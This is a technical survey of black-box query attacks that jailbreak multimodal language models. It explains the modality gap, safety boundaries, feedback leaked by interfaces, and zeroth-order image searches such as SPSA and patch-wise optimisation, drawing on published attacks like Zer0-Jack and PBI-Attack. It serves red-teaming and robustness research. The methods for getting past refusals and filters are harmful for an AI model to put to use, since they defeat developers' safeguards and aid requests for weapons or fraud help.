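# Black-box query attacks on the safety behaviour of multimodal models

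## Multimodal models and where their refusals begin

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train such models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give a response its safety rules forbid. An attacker can vary both the wording of the request and the pixels of the accompanying image. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and has no access to the model's weights, gradients or internal activations. A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the one response it returns. Queries cost money and may attract attention, so the attacker has to find a working image and prompt within a limited number of them. Measuring how well a search does this requires first defining its goal, which depends on how images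 enter the language model and on what can stop the reply.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a picture must also be converted into vectors. Usually a vision encoder, a neural network trained beforehand on images, cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, a much smaller network, then converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. The same layers of the language model process the image and text vectors as one sequence, which *LatentLens* (2026) writes as [p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n], where each pᵢ is a projected image vector, or visual token, and each eⱼ is the vector of a text token.

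In Google's Gemma 3, the encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages them down to a 16 × 16 grid, and passes the resulting 256 visual tokens through a linear projection (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token summarises a square 56 pixels wide. The Qwen3-VL models merge every 2 × 2 block of image features into one token, and also add features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with the language model, and that some recent models have no separate encoder and feed pixel patches straight into the language model.

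These designs all let an attacker make small changes to the model's input through the image. Changing a pixel by one brightness level out of 255 slightly shifts the visual tokens, and with them the model's output probabilities. Text doesn't allow such small changes because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary.

### What can refuse

A refusal may come from the model itself, as a result of its safety training. Deployed products usually also have classifiers, with an input filter that checks the request and an output filter that checks the reply before the user gets it. OpenAI describes its approach to cyber abuse as a stack of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. In its image generator, OpenAI runs a monitor over all text and image input and again over the finished picture. A flagged request is not always refused. When a classifier flags a biology request to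 Claude Fable 5, Anthropic re-routes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability and may well answer it.

### Why training on text may not cover pictures

The innermost layer has a known weakness because connecting an encoder to a finished language model teaches the model what pictures show, but not when to refuse. In the first training stage of Qwen3-VL, for example, the Qwen Team updated only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, and left the language model frozen. If most of the later safety examples are text, the model learns to refuse based on vectors that come from words, and a picture with the same meaning may produce vectors in a different region of the space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models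 with a larger gap are more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts. *VLM-Guard* (2025) also attributes the loss of safety to this gap, which blurs the text model's clear distinction between harmful and harmless queries.

There is behavioural evidence too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, paired images with one fixed, neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 89.2% when it contained the harmful request as written words. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking the figures were 10.4% and 61.7%. Refusal seems to come back once the picture turns into text. Inside the ten models they tested, Li and colleagues found 88 neurons on average whose removal substantially reduced refusal of harmful text, and at most nine per model for harmful images. (They also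 report that nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmful images that came with an unrelated, harmless question. That is weaker evidence, since answering the harmless question is often the right thing to do.)

Most of these failures occur even though the model can perceive the hazard. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and asked three models whether a harmless-sounding request was safe given the picture. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it answered correctly when asked about the detail directly. The information was present in the visual tokens but was lost before it reached the text after them. When the researchers strengthened the attention from that text to the relevant visual tokens, the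 models caught 32 of 59 hazards they had missed.

Adding an image to a request can make a model either stricter or more permissive. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white canvas to requests that never mention an image. Refusal changed clearly in 17 of 22 model settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in seven. In one of the looser settings, refusal of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that image input shifts a model's activations in a "safer" direction, so the model underrates the harm. The later measurements do not support this as a general rule.

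Zhang and colleagues say their result disproves Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used flagrantly harmful ones. Half of their models refused these more than 90% of the time whatever the picture, which left little room for an image to matter. Zhang and colleagues included 1,319 harmless requests that merely sound risky, many of them close to the point where a model changes its answer. The choice of models probably accounts for some of the rest, since the largest drops on harmful requests occurred in models that Li and colleagues did not test. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that refusal depends mostly on the text when the request is blatantly harmful and the model is well trained.

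### The boundary, defined

Take an image x and a prompt t, send the pair to the system, and give the response to a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as unsafe. Let p(x,t) be the probability that the judge calls it unsafe. Choose a threshold τ, say one half. The safety boundary is the set of pairs for which

p(x,t) = τ.

Pairs with p above 0.5 lie on the unsafe side of the boundary. Because pixel values are whole numbers and prompts consist of words, p can jump from 0.3 to 0.7 between neighbouring inputs without equalling 0.5, in which case the boundary runs between them. The safe side includes both refusals and safe answers, such as naming the colour of a bicycle in an uploaded photograph. The boundary therefore separates refusal from unsafe compliance only for requests that the safety rules forbid, which are the requests a jailbreak search starts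 from.

The definition uses a probability because the same input can produce different responses. Language models usually draw each token at random from a computed distribution. Even when Zhang and colleagues removed this randomness by always taking the most likely token, on their own hardware, repeated runs differed slightly. Estimating p therefore requires repeating the query. If the judge marks k of n responses unsafe, the estimate is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). This error is largest at p = 0.5, the natural threshold, so that threshold takes the most queries to locate. A hundred queries there leave a standard error of about 0.05.

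The measured boundary depends on which judge grades the answers. In the blank-image study, two judge models using the same rubric agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 answers, but they were judging only whether the model had refused. It is harder to agree on whether an answer is unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes responses that decline the explicit request but then give related practical detail. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively and counted many of these as failures, even where the text discouraged the act. A more lenient grader would have put the same inputs on the other side of the boundary.

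Refusals also depend on how the model is configured. The same card compares one set of weights in two settings, through the programming interface with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and on the consumer site with one. Harmful requests drew a harmless response 94.67% of the time in the first setting and 99.53% in the second. The system prompt thus cut the failure rate about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, with the production monitors off in both settings. The refusal boundary can also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that this boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. If an attacker's early queries trigger that flag, the boundary could move during the search.

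An outsider meets all of this at once. Suppose that for some pair the input filter passes the request with probability a, the model then responds unsafely with probability m, and the output filter misses such a response with probability b. Leaving re-routing aside,

p = a · m · b.

With a = 0.5, m = 0.8 and b = 0.25, the product is 0.1. The model alone is far above a threshold of 0.5, while the full system is far below it. A system with no filters and a model that responds unsafely one time in ten would also give 0.1, and an outside observer could not distinguish the two systems unless the reply showed which layer had acted. Filters that only block can shrink the unsafe region but never enlarge it. Re-routing adds a term for the second model, and can enlarge the region if that model is more compliant than the first. Published figures often describe m alone. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests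 in the Astra card on the model without its production safeguards, and the blank-image study used open models with no filters around them. Neither measures the boundary that a customer would encounter in a finished product.

### Three awkward responses

Suppose a system answers a forbidden request with a few vague generalities. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) grades responses as safe with refusal, safe with warning, or unsafe. A response is unsafe if it misses the risk and "directly answers the user's request or related content", so generalities without a warning would probably count as unsafe. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests score responses by whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harm, and by that standard the same text is harmless. If the system always gives this response, p is 1 under the first judge and 0 under the second, which is consistent with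 the definition of p only because the definition specifies the judge.

Judges score a confident but factually wrong answer differently depending on what they measure. A judge that measures willingness to help counts the answer as a success for the attacker, while one that checks results does not. For example, in an internal test of cyber safeguards, Anthropic gives an automated attacker a concrete goal in a sandbox and checks whether the attacker achieved it, a check that false instructions fail. Both kinds of judge are defensible, but the first measures whether the safety training held and the second measures whether anyone gained anything, so boundaries drawn with different kinds of judge should not be compared.

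In the last case, the system refuses a request nine times in ten and answers unsafely one time in ten, so p = 0.1. The system counts as refusing this request if τ = 0.5 but as unsafe if τ = 0.05, and the choice of τ should take into account how often an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. OpenAI's multi-turn test credits the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts.

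### How far away the boundary is

Attack papers usually report how much they changed a benign starting input, such as an ordinary photograph. The most common measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write the distance as a fraction of 255. If three values go from 100, 120 and 200 to 104, 120 and 192, the distance is 8/255, because the largest change is 8. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here about 8.9/255. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe both as constraints that keep a change imperceptible. Even so, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker set each of the roughly 2.4 million values in an 896 × 896 colour image to any of up to 17 levels.

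For a fixed prompt, the distance from a starting image x₀ to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to the image that reaches p ≥ τ. A search can only give an upper bound on this distance. If a search succeeds with a change of 12/255, the distance is at most 12/255, but a failed search shows very little about it.

Pixel distance is a rough guide to what a person notices. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a very large L-infinity distance, though nobody would see the difference. Perceptual distance is meant to correct this by comparing the features that a fixed vision network computes for each image, but the result then depends on the network. Pixel distance is also a rough guide to what the model does. In the blank-image study, a photograph and a white canvas were very different in pixels but changed refusal by nearly the same amount in most settings (the correlation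 across the 22 settings was 0.97). When the attacker starts from text alone and adds a picture, there is no starting image to measure from.

Changes to a prompt are usually measured by similarity of meaning. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This score is used to check that a rewritten request still asks for the same thing, but it can mislead on short edits. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues pair a photograph of a cliff-edge railing with the question of whether one can stand behind the railing, and then whether one can stand beyond it. Changing that one word keeps most of the meaning but reverses the safe answer. Image distance and prompt distance have no common unit, so measuring a change to both takes two numbers.

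### Three things it is not

An image classifier has a decision boundary where the scores of two labels are equal. It outputs the label directly, so no judge is needed, and a fixed classifier always puts the same image on the same side. An input filter is such a classifier, so a deployed system may contain boundaries of this kind. The safety boundary, however, is a property of the whole chain, which ends in free text that a judge reads.

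Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JailBound*, look for a boundary inside the model. They record the activations h at the layers where image and text information combine, label each input safe or unsafe, and fit a logistic regression at each layer. The internal boundary is the plane w·h + b = 0, where the fitted classifier is undecided. They report 100% accuracy at every layer, but in a space of thousands of dimensions a plane can separate a modest number of examples under almost any labelling. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues have firmer evidence that something like this boundary exists. They found that removing a single direction from the activations erased most of the gap between a model's safe and unsafe verdicts. Those verdicts were answers to a direct question about safety, however, and a model that judges a request unsafe may not refuse it. Zhang and colleagues tracked a known internal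 refusal signal in five models. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, the blank image raised refusal of harmless requests by 19 points, while the signal predicted a fall of about 2. A black-box attacker cannot find the internal plane without access to activations, and an input that crosses it may still not change what the system does.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. It leaves p near zero, as a harmless answer would, so getting a system to answer a harmless question it had been refusing is not a jailbreak. To distinguish over-refusal from jailbreaks, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses the same prompt throughout, a plain request to describe the image, and varies whether the instruction written in the image is dangerous or innocent. Zhang and colleagues use the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests to calculate how well a model distinguishes the two kinds and how readily it refuses overall.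 They call the second measure the model's refusal threshold, which is a property of the model and is unrelated to the τ an analyst picks. Attaching a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones, making the model worse at telling them apart.

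## What an outsider learns from one query

An attacker who cannot see inside a system can locate its safety boundary only from what each query returns, and some systems return far more than others. Researchers use the term "black-box" for nearly all of them. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on attacking image classifiers, noted that the term's meaning varies with what the attacker can do. It used "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target at all, and "black-box" for one who can submit any image and read the classifier's confidence in every label. Someone typing into a chat page sees only a reply. Without the confidences, a search can need at least a hundred times as many queries.

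### From a probability to a single bit

Take a harmless problem. A model looks at a photograph of a red bicycle and completes the sentence "The bicycle is", and someone wants a small change to the photograph that makes the model answer "blue". The most useful thing a query could return is the probability of that chosen answer. For a target text y of several tokens, the model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

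log p(y | x, t) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the image and t the prompt. Suppose a change to a few pixels raises the probability of "blue" from 0.001 to 0.002. Two queries reveal the improvement, although the model still answers "red" almost every time. Someone who could only read sampled answers would have to tell one "blue" in a thousand from two in a thousand. That takes roughly 12,000 answers for each version of the photograph before the expected difference reaches twice its standard error.

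If a query returns a number that changes with every small change to the input, an outsider can use zeroth-order optimisation, which needs function values but no gradients. One such number is the probability that the model assigns to a text the user chooses. Ordinary chat services do not return this probability, but anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can compute it.

Some developer interfaces return part of this information by giving the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position of the reply. *Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024), which describes an attack on multimodal models, reports that OpenAI's interface gave the top 20 and Anthropic's gave none. Providers can change this with any release, so these findings may no longer hold in 2026. In the bicycle problem, a list of 20 helps once "blue" is on it. Until then, the attacker learns only that "blue" is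 less likely than the twentieth token. The list also covers only continuations of what the model wrote, so if the reply begins "I see a red", the attacker still doesn't know how likely "The bicycle is blue" was.

A chat service returns the text of its reply, which the attacker can grade with their own judge. A grader for the bicycle problem might give 0 for "red", 0.5 for "purple" and 1 for "blue". These scores can guide a search as long as the replies differ in ways the judge can rank. If every candidate draws the same short refusal, they all get the same score, and the scores can't guide the search. But a reply may also contain reasons, which the attacker can pass to a second language model that rewrites the request.

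*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs 37 published attacks under common conditions, uses "black-box" only for attacks in which the attacker sees the final output but no token scores. Against GPT-5.2, PAIR, in which a language model refines the prompt over repeated rounds, still succeeded on 38.5% of requests. GPTFuzzer, which also learns from replies, made far more calls than most of the other methods but succeeded on 11.0%, so much depends on how the attacker uses the replies.

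One-bit feedback reveals only whether the system blocked or allowed the input. An input filter that returns a standard error message gives only this bit, and a chat service that openly refuses may reveal more. A service that quietly re-routes flagged requests to another model could hide even the bit. Far from the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs, the bit is nearly useless because all the neighbouring inputs return the same value. But an attacker who already has one blocked and one allowed picture can test the picture halfway between them, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original gap. This gives the attacker a distance to the boundary, which a search can then try to shorten.

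### What less feedback cost on image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers provide the best measurements of how many more queries an attacker needs when the model returns less feedback. ZOO used the classifier's scores, and estimated how the score changed with each colour value by evaluating the model slightly above and below the current value. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one complete estimate takes 536,406 evaluations, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore updated a small batch of values at a time, starting with those that seemed to matter most.

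*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's top label and not its scores. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may be pure noise, and takes small random steps towards the original photograph, rejecting any step that makes the classifier right again. On a standard network it made about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while a strong attack with access to gradients needed about 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The final distortions were similar in size, so the main effect of the missing information was to increase the number of queries. Most of those queries went into small refinements, and the changes to the photograph became almost imperceptible long before the search converged.

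*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) varied the feedback an attacker received from each query while holding the classifier, the goal and the permitted distortion fixed. The goal was to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all labels, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rate fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% to 90%, although the last figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000.

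To work without scores, Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute by adding random noise to the current image many times and measuring how often the classifier still returned the wanted label. An image deep inside the region with that label keeps it under most noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so this rate behaves like a confidence score. Each estimate takes many queries, which accounts for most of the extra expense. At the price they quote for one commercial classifier, $2.40 per thousand predictions, 11,550 queries cost about $28 and 2.7 million about $6,500.

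Better algorithms have since lowered these query counts. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It recolours square patches at random positions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best comparable earlier attack.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries needed with label-only access by choosing a better starting direction. The method derives this direction from the frequency pattern of the photograph itself, without using any queries. The boundary lay at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078 (on a scale from 0 to 1) along this direction, against 0.363 along a direction of Gaussian noise. The attack aimed for any wrong label, which is easier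 than a chosen one, so the results do not directly update the 2.7 million figure. They do show that the 2018 gap reflected the algorithms of the time as well as the feedback.

### When the output is sampled text

These counts do not carry over to jailbreaks, partly because label-only attacks must start from an input that already gets the output the attacker wants. Such an input is easy to find for a classifier. Random noise will do if any wrong label counts, and a photograph of a dog will do if the wanted label is "dog". A jailbreak would have to start from an input that already draws an unsafe response, which is what the attacker is looking for. One-bit feedback can help an attacker who has such an input make the change to the image smaller, but an attacker without one gets a long run of identical refusals.

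Because the model's replies vary randomly, the attacker has to repeat queries. Halving the gap between two pictures relies on every answer being correct, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, ten answers in a row are all right only 35% of the time. Repetition is needed most near the boundary, where most of the search takes place.

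Text also has no counterpart to the target label in an attack on a classifier. Thousands of different replies could count as unsafe, and no interface returns their combined probability. Attacks that use probabilities therefore measure the probability of a stand-in, such as a sentence of agreement at the start of the reply. A model can agree in its first sentence and decline in its second, so even the most detailed feedback does not measure the p that defines the safety boundary.

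### What published attacks assume

Three attacks on multimodal models that their authors call black-box differ a good deal in the access they need. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, present a method named ZO-SPSA and describe an attacker who works through inputs and outputs alone. The quantity their search minimises is

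Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x, t),

where the yᵢ are harmful responses chosen in advance. Reading replies does not give an attacker this number. Guan and colleagues could compute it because they ran three open models on their own GPU. Their search uses no gradients, which makes it black-box in the sense of the ZOO paper. Their conclusion that the results underscore the real-world feasibility of such attacks goes further than the experiments, which included no service that returns only text.

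Zer0-Jack also optimises the probability of a chosen text, in its case an agreeable opening. Chen, Wang and Wei write that the method cannot directly attack the web versions of commercial models, or interfaces that return no token scores. With token scores, its success rates on a set of harmful requests put to three open models of modest size were within two percentage points of those of an attack with full access to gradients. They also tried it on GPT-4o through the developer interface, where they could obtain the necessary probabilities, at a cost of about $0.80 per request. A text prompt alone succeeded on 30% of requests, and the same prompt with an optimised image on 69%. This kind of access therefore existed for at least one leading commercial model in 2024, but it depended on what the provider chose to expose. Chen, Wang and Wei suggest that providers weigh transparency against this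 risk.

*PBI-Attack* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the position of a chat service user, since its search scores the text of the replies. Before the search, however, it prepares the image on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. For the three closed targets, Gemini, GPT-4 and Qwen-VL, the surrogate was MiniGPT-4, an open model. Replacing the prepared image with a random one lowered the success rate from 71.7% to 52.1% on Gemini, from 63.2% to 48.3% on GPT-4 and from 67.1% to 50.6% on Qwen-VL. With no attack, the rates were between 13% and 19%.

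On these figures, scoring replies accounts for more of the gain than the surrogate does. But the random start may not isolate the effect of the replies, because the published algorithm's later stage also uses an open model's feature extractor to combine images.

PBI-Attack guides its search with a toxicity score from classifiers trained to detect language such as insults, threats and profanity. A polite, detailed guide to committing fraud could score low on all of these. Cheng and colleagues, who used a separate judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded, found that on three open models, searches guided by toxicity still succeeded at least as often as those guided by the probability of harmful content (94.9% against 93.9%, 93.2% against 90.6%, and 89.3% against 82.5%). They conclude that white-box access is unnecessary.

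That is plausible for the final success rate, but it ignores the number of queries needed. Because replies vary so much, Cheng and colleagues sent each candidate pair to the target ten times and averaged the scores, whereas an attacker can read a probability from one call. The comparison did not hold the number of queries equal, so it cannot show that text is as informative per query as a probability.

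### Counting queries

A query budget B is the largest number of target queries an attacker may use on one request. If each step of a search needs N queries, the attacker can take B/N steps, so a budget of 10,000 with 50 queries per step allows 200 steps. An attacker who averages ten replies per candidate can compare 100 candidates with a budget of 1,000. An attack may use far fewer queries than its budget allows. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million queries in the setting with full probabilities, and the median attack used about 1% of that.

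Readers need to interpret published totals before comparing them with a query budget. Guan and colleagues report 50,000 forward passes when they describe their experiment, but 50,000 iterations when they discuss the resources it needs. Each iteration evaluates two versions of the image, so 50,000 iterations would mean 100,000 evaluations. Scoring several target responses separately would raise the total further. However, the search produces a single image that the attacker can pair with many requests. Averaged over the 100 requests in one of their tests, the total is 500 evaluations per request if they ran 50,000, or 1,000 if they ran 100,000.

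In recent evaluations, attacks that read only the model's replies appear to need far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues report 9,705 calls for GPTFuzzer against GPT-5.2, 3,224 for DrAttack and 1,161 for Crescendo. They do not state clearly whether these are totals or averages per request. Totals are more plausible, since GPTFuzzer would otherwise have used an average of 9.44 million tokens per request. All the success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 requests. If the figures are totals over 200 requests, GPTFuzzer made about 49 calls per request, DrAttack 16 and Crescendo six. A method that needs tens of thousands of evaluations to prepare an image would have to reuse that image for a very large number of requests to average so few.

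The query budget counts only calls that reach the target, so it is a good measure of how much the provider could notice but understates the resources the attacker uses. In the OpenRT experiments, one language model wrote and revised the attacks, another judged the replies, and some methods also used an image generator and a vision model. Having a judge grade every reply doubles the number of model calls but adds no target queries.

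A query count also leaves out work done on a surrogate. When Cheng and colleagues ran PBI-Attack on MiniGPT-4, they recorded 27.9 hours of preparation and about two minutes for the attack itself. An attack prepared entirely on a surrogate and then tried once on the target counts as one query, however long the preparation took.

Even among target queries, a one-word reply and a long conversation turn each count as one query. Crescendo, which steers the model over several turns, made about an eighth as many calls as GPTFuzzer but used about two thirds as many tokens, probably because each turn resends the earlier conversation.

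## Searching an image without access to gradients

If each query returns a number that changes smoothly with the image, an attacker can use pairs of queries to estimate which changes will lower that number. In the bicycle problem, let x be the list of the photograph's colour values and let f(x) be −log p("blue"), which falls as "blue" becomes more likely. The gradient ∇f lists the rate at which f rises as each colour value rises. Someone with the model's weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, then change each colour value slightly in the direction that lowers f. Zeroth-order optimisation instead estimates the gradient from values of f alone.

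### One slope from two queries

With ZOO's method of estimating each entry separately, an image with d values takes 2d queries, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) points out. That is 301,056 queries for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The alternative is to change every value at once. Draw a list u of d random numbers, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability, choose a small step h, query the images x + hu and x − hu, and compute

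g = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] u / 2h.

For small h, the two queries return approximately

f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + h(∇f·u) + ½h²c

f(x − hu) ≈ f(x) − h(∇f·u) + ½h²c,

where ∇f·u is the slope of f along u (multiply matching entries and add them up) and c is the curvature of f along u. Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x) and the curvature term and leaves 2h(∇f·u), so g ≈ (∇f·u)u. If f rises along u, the slope is positive and g points the same way as u. If f falls along u, the slope is negative and g points the opposite way. Either way g points uphill, and a small enough step against it lowers f, as long as the two readings are exact.

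For example, the function f = 3a − b has gradient (3, −1) everywhere. Along u = (1, 1), the two readings differ by 4h, so the slope is 2 and g = (2, 2). This estimate has the wrong sign for b because a and b moved together and the effect of a outweighed that of b. Along u = (1, −1), the readings differ by 8h, so the slope is 4 and g = (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient. With directions made of +1s and −1s, each entry of g equals the true entry plus or minus every other entry of the gradient. The signs are random, so these extra terms average to zero over many directions.

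In practice, a search usually takes a small step after each pair of queries instead of averaging first, and lets the errors cancel over the following steps. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes this procedure, called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). One of its examples tunes the 412 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated wastewater plant. Over 80 iterations, SPSA used 160 measurements, while the method that changes one weight at a time used 65,920. After the first few iterations, the two controllers performed about equally well.

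### The cost of dimension

The interference grows with the number of colour values, d. In the toy problem, the two estimates have squared lengths of 8 and 32. Their average is 20, twice the gradient's squared length of 10. For directions made of +1s and −1s, this ratio is always d. For normally distributed directions it is d + 2, as *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011) shows. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so a single estimate is typically about 388 times as long as the gradient (the square root of 150,528), and almost all of that length is interference.

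The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient measures how useful the direction is. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so a random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/d along any fixed direction. That component is close to normally distributed when d is large, and its average size is

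√(2/(πd)).

This comes to 0.002 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 0.014 for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. Lucky draws don't help much, because the cosine for the full image is below 0.0025 in at least 60% of draws, by a lemma in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024). A smaller h doesn't help either. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the squared error grows in proportion to d even as h goes to zero, because the error comes from the choice of direction.

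Averaging b directions divides the squared error by about b but takes b times as many queries. *AutoZOOM* (2018), an attack on image classifiers, averages several directions only after it has found an image that fools the classifier, because making the change less visible requires more precision. Before that point, it is usually better to use the queries to take more steps than to make each step more accurate.

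In *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, Shamir (2015) proves that for convex functions (bowl-shaped ones with no false minima), the error after T steps is at most proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of values being searched. For an image, d is the number of colour values, so a search over four times as many needs four times as many steps to keep the same guarantee. Apart from a constant factor, this guarantee is the best possible, because it matches a lower bound from *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013). The loss of a multimodal model is not convex, so the theorem is only a guide to how the number of steps grows with d.

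The large saving Spall found over changing one value at a time depends on how long the steps can be, so it need not contradict this. If f curves equally strongly in every direction, an estimate full of interference overshoots unless the step size is about d times smaller. The search then needs about d times as many steps, but each step uses 1/d as many queries, so the total is roughly the same. Random directions save queries when something else already forces the steps to be small, such as noise in the measurements, or when f curves strongly in only a few directions, so most of the interference is harmless.

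Attacks on multimodal models seem to be in the favourable case. Guan and colleagues ran their whole ZO-SPSA search with 50,000 or 100,000 evaluations, depending on how one reads their count. Even 100,000 is only a third of what one complete coordinate-by-coordinate estimate would need for a 224 × 224 image. They report 5,000 iterations for the white-box attack they compare with and 50,000 for their own. This factor of ten is much smaller than the factor of 388 that the cosine might suggest, perhaps because many different images would work and the search only has to find one.

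### Steps that discard the length

Guan and colleagues describe their estimate as "dimension-free". That is true of the number of queries per step, which is two for an image of any size. It is false of the variance, which grows with d as it does for every estimator of this kind. Their search gets away with it largely because it throws the length of the estimate away. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by the same fixed amount α:

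x ← x − α · sign(g).

Because the step uses only the signs of the estimate's entries, an estimate 388 times too long produces the same step as one of the right length. Each step amounts to drawing a random pattern of ups and downs, trying the pattern and its reverse, and moving according to which gave the lower loss. Liu and colleagues note that taking signs scales down the errors in individual entries. However, it also makes the step as large in directions where f hardly changes as in directions where it changes a lot.

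The sign step also protects the search from a flaw in its formula. Spall's version of the estimator divides the difference by each entry of u, whereas the formula above multiplies by it. The two are identical when the entries are +1 and −1. Guan and colleagues divide by normally distributed entries, which Spall's conditions rule out because such entries can fall arbitrarily close to zero and make the estimate extremely large. But dividing by a number and multiplying by it give the same sign, so the sign step keeps these extreme values out of the image. A small mismatch remains because the search measures the slope along u but moves along the signs of u. For a gradient spread over many colour values, this lowers the expected cosine by about a fifth.

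Spall's proof of convergence requires both α and h to shrink towards zero at suitable rates, but ZO-SPSA keeps them constant, so the proof does not apply. Guan and colleagues found that the loss fluctuated within a band instead of falling steadily, and they argue that an attack can succeed without convergence. Their figures support this, but also show that the result depends on when the search stops. In one test, apparently on MiniGPT-4, the model continued a text with toxic language 39.7% of the time after 5,000 iterations, 54.0% after 10,000, 37.5% after 20,000, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000, compared with 34.8% for an unaltered image. The paper's main result for MiniGPT-4 on this benchmark, 54.1%, is almost identical to the peak, which suggests that the reported image came from the best stopping point. An attacker would need further queries to find that point.

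Using past estimates more carefully can reduce the number of steps. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) compares methods that adapt each step to running averages of earlier estimates. To attack a classifier on one image of a handwritten digit, two older methods of this type needed about 15,500 iterations on average, and the new one needed 2,900. Such an image has only 784 pixels, so the counts are a poor guide to photographs, but the roughly fivefold difference is a fair sign that the simple search wastes information.

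### Searching one patch at a time

Zer0-Jack reduces the number of dimensions it searches at once by changing only a small part of the image at each step. It divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. For each patch in turn, it draws a random direction within the patch, makes two queries, and updates the image before moving to the next patch. One pass over the image takes 98 queries. Chen and colleagues argue that working with about 2% of the values at a time greatly reduces the estimation error.

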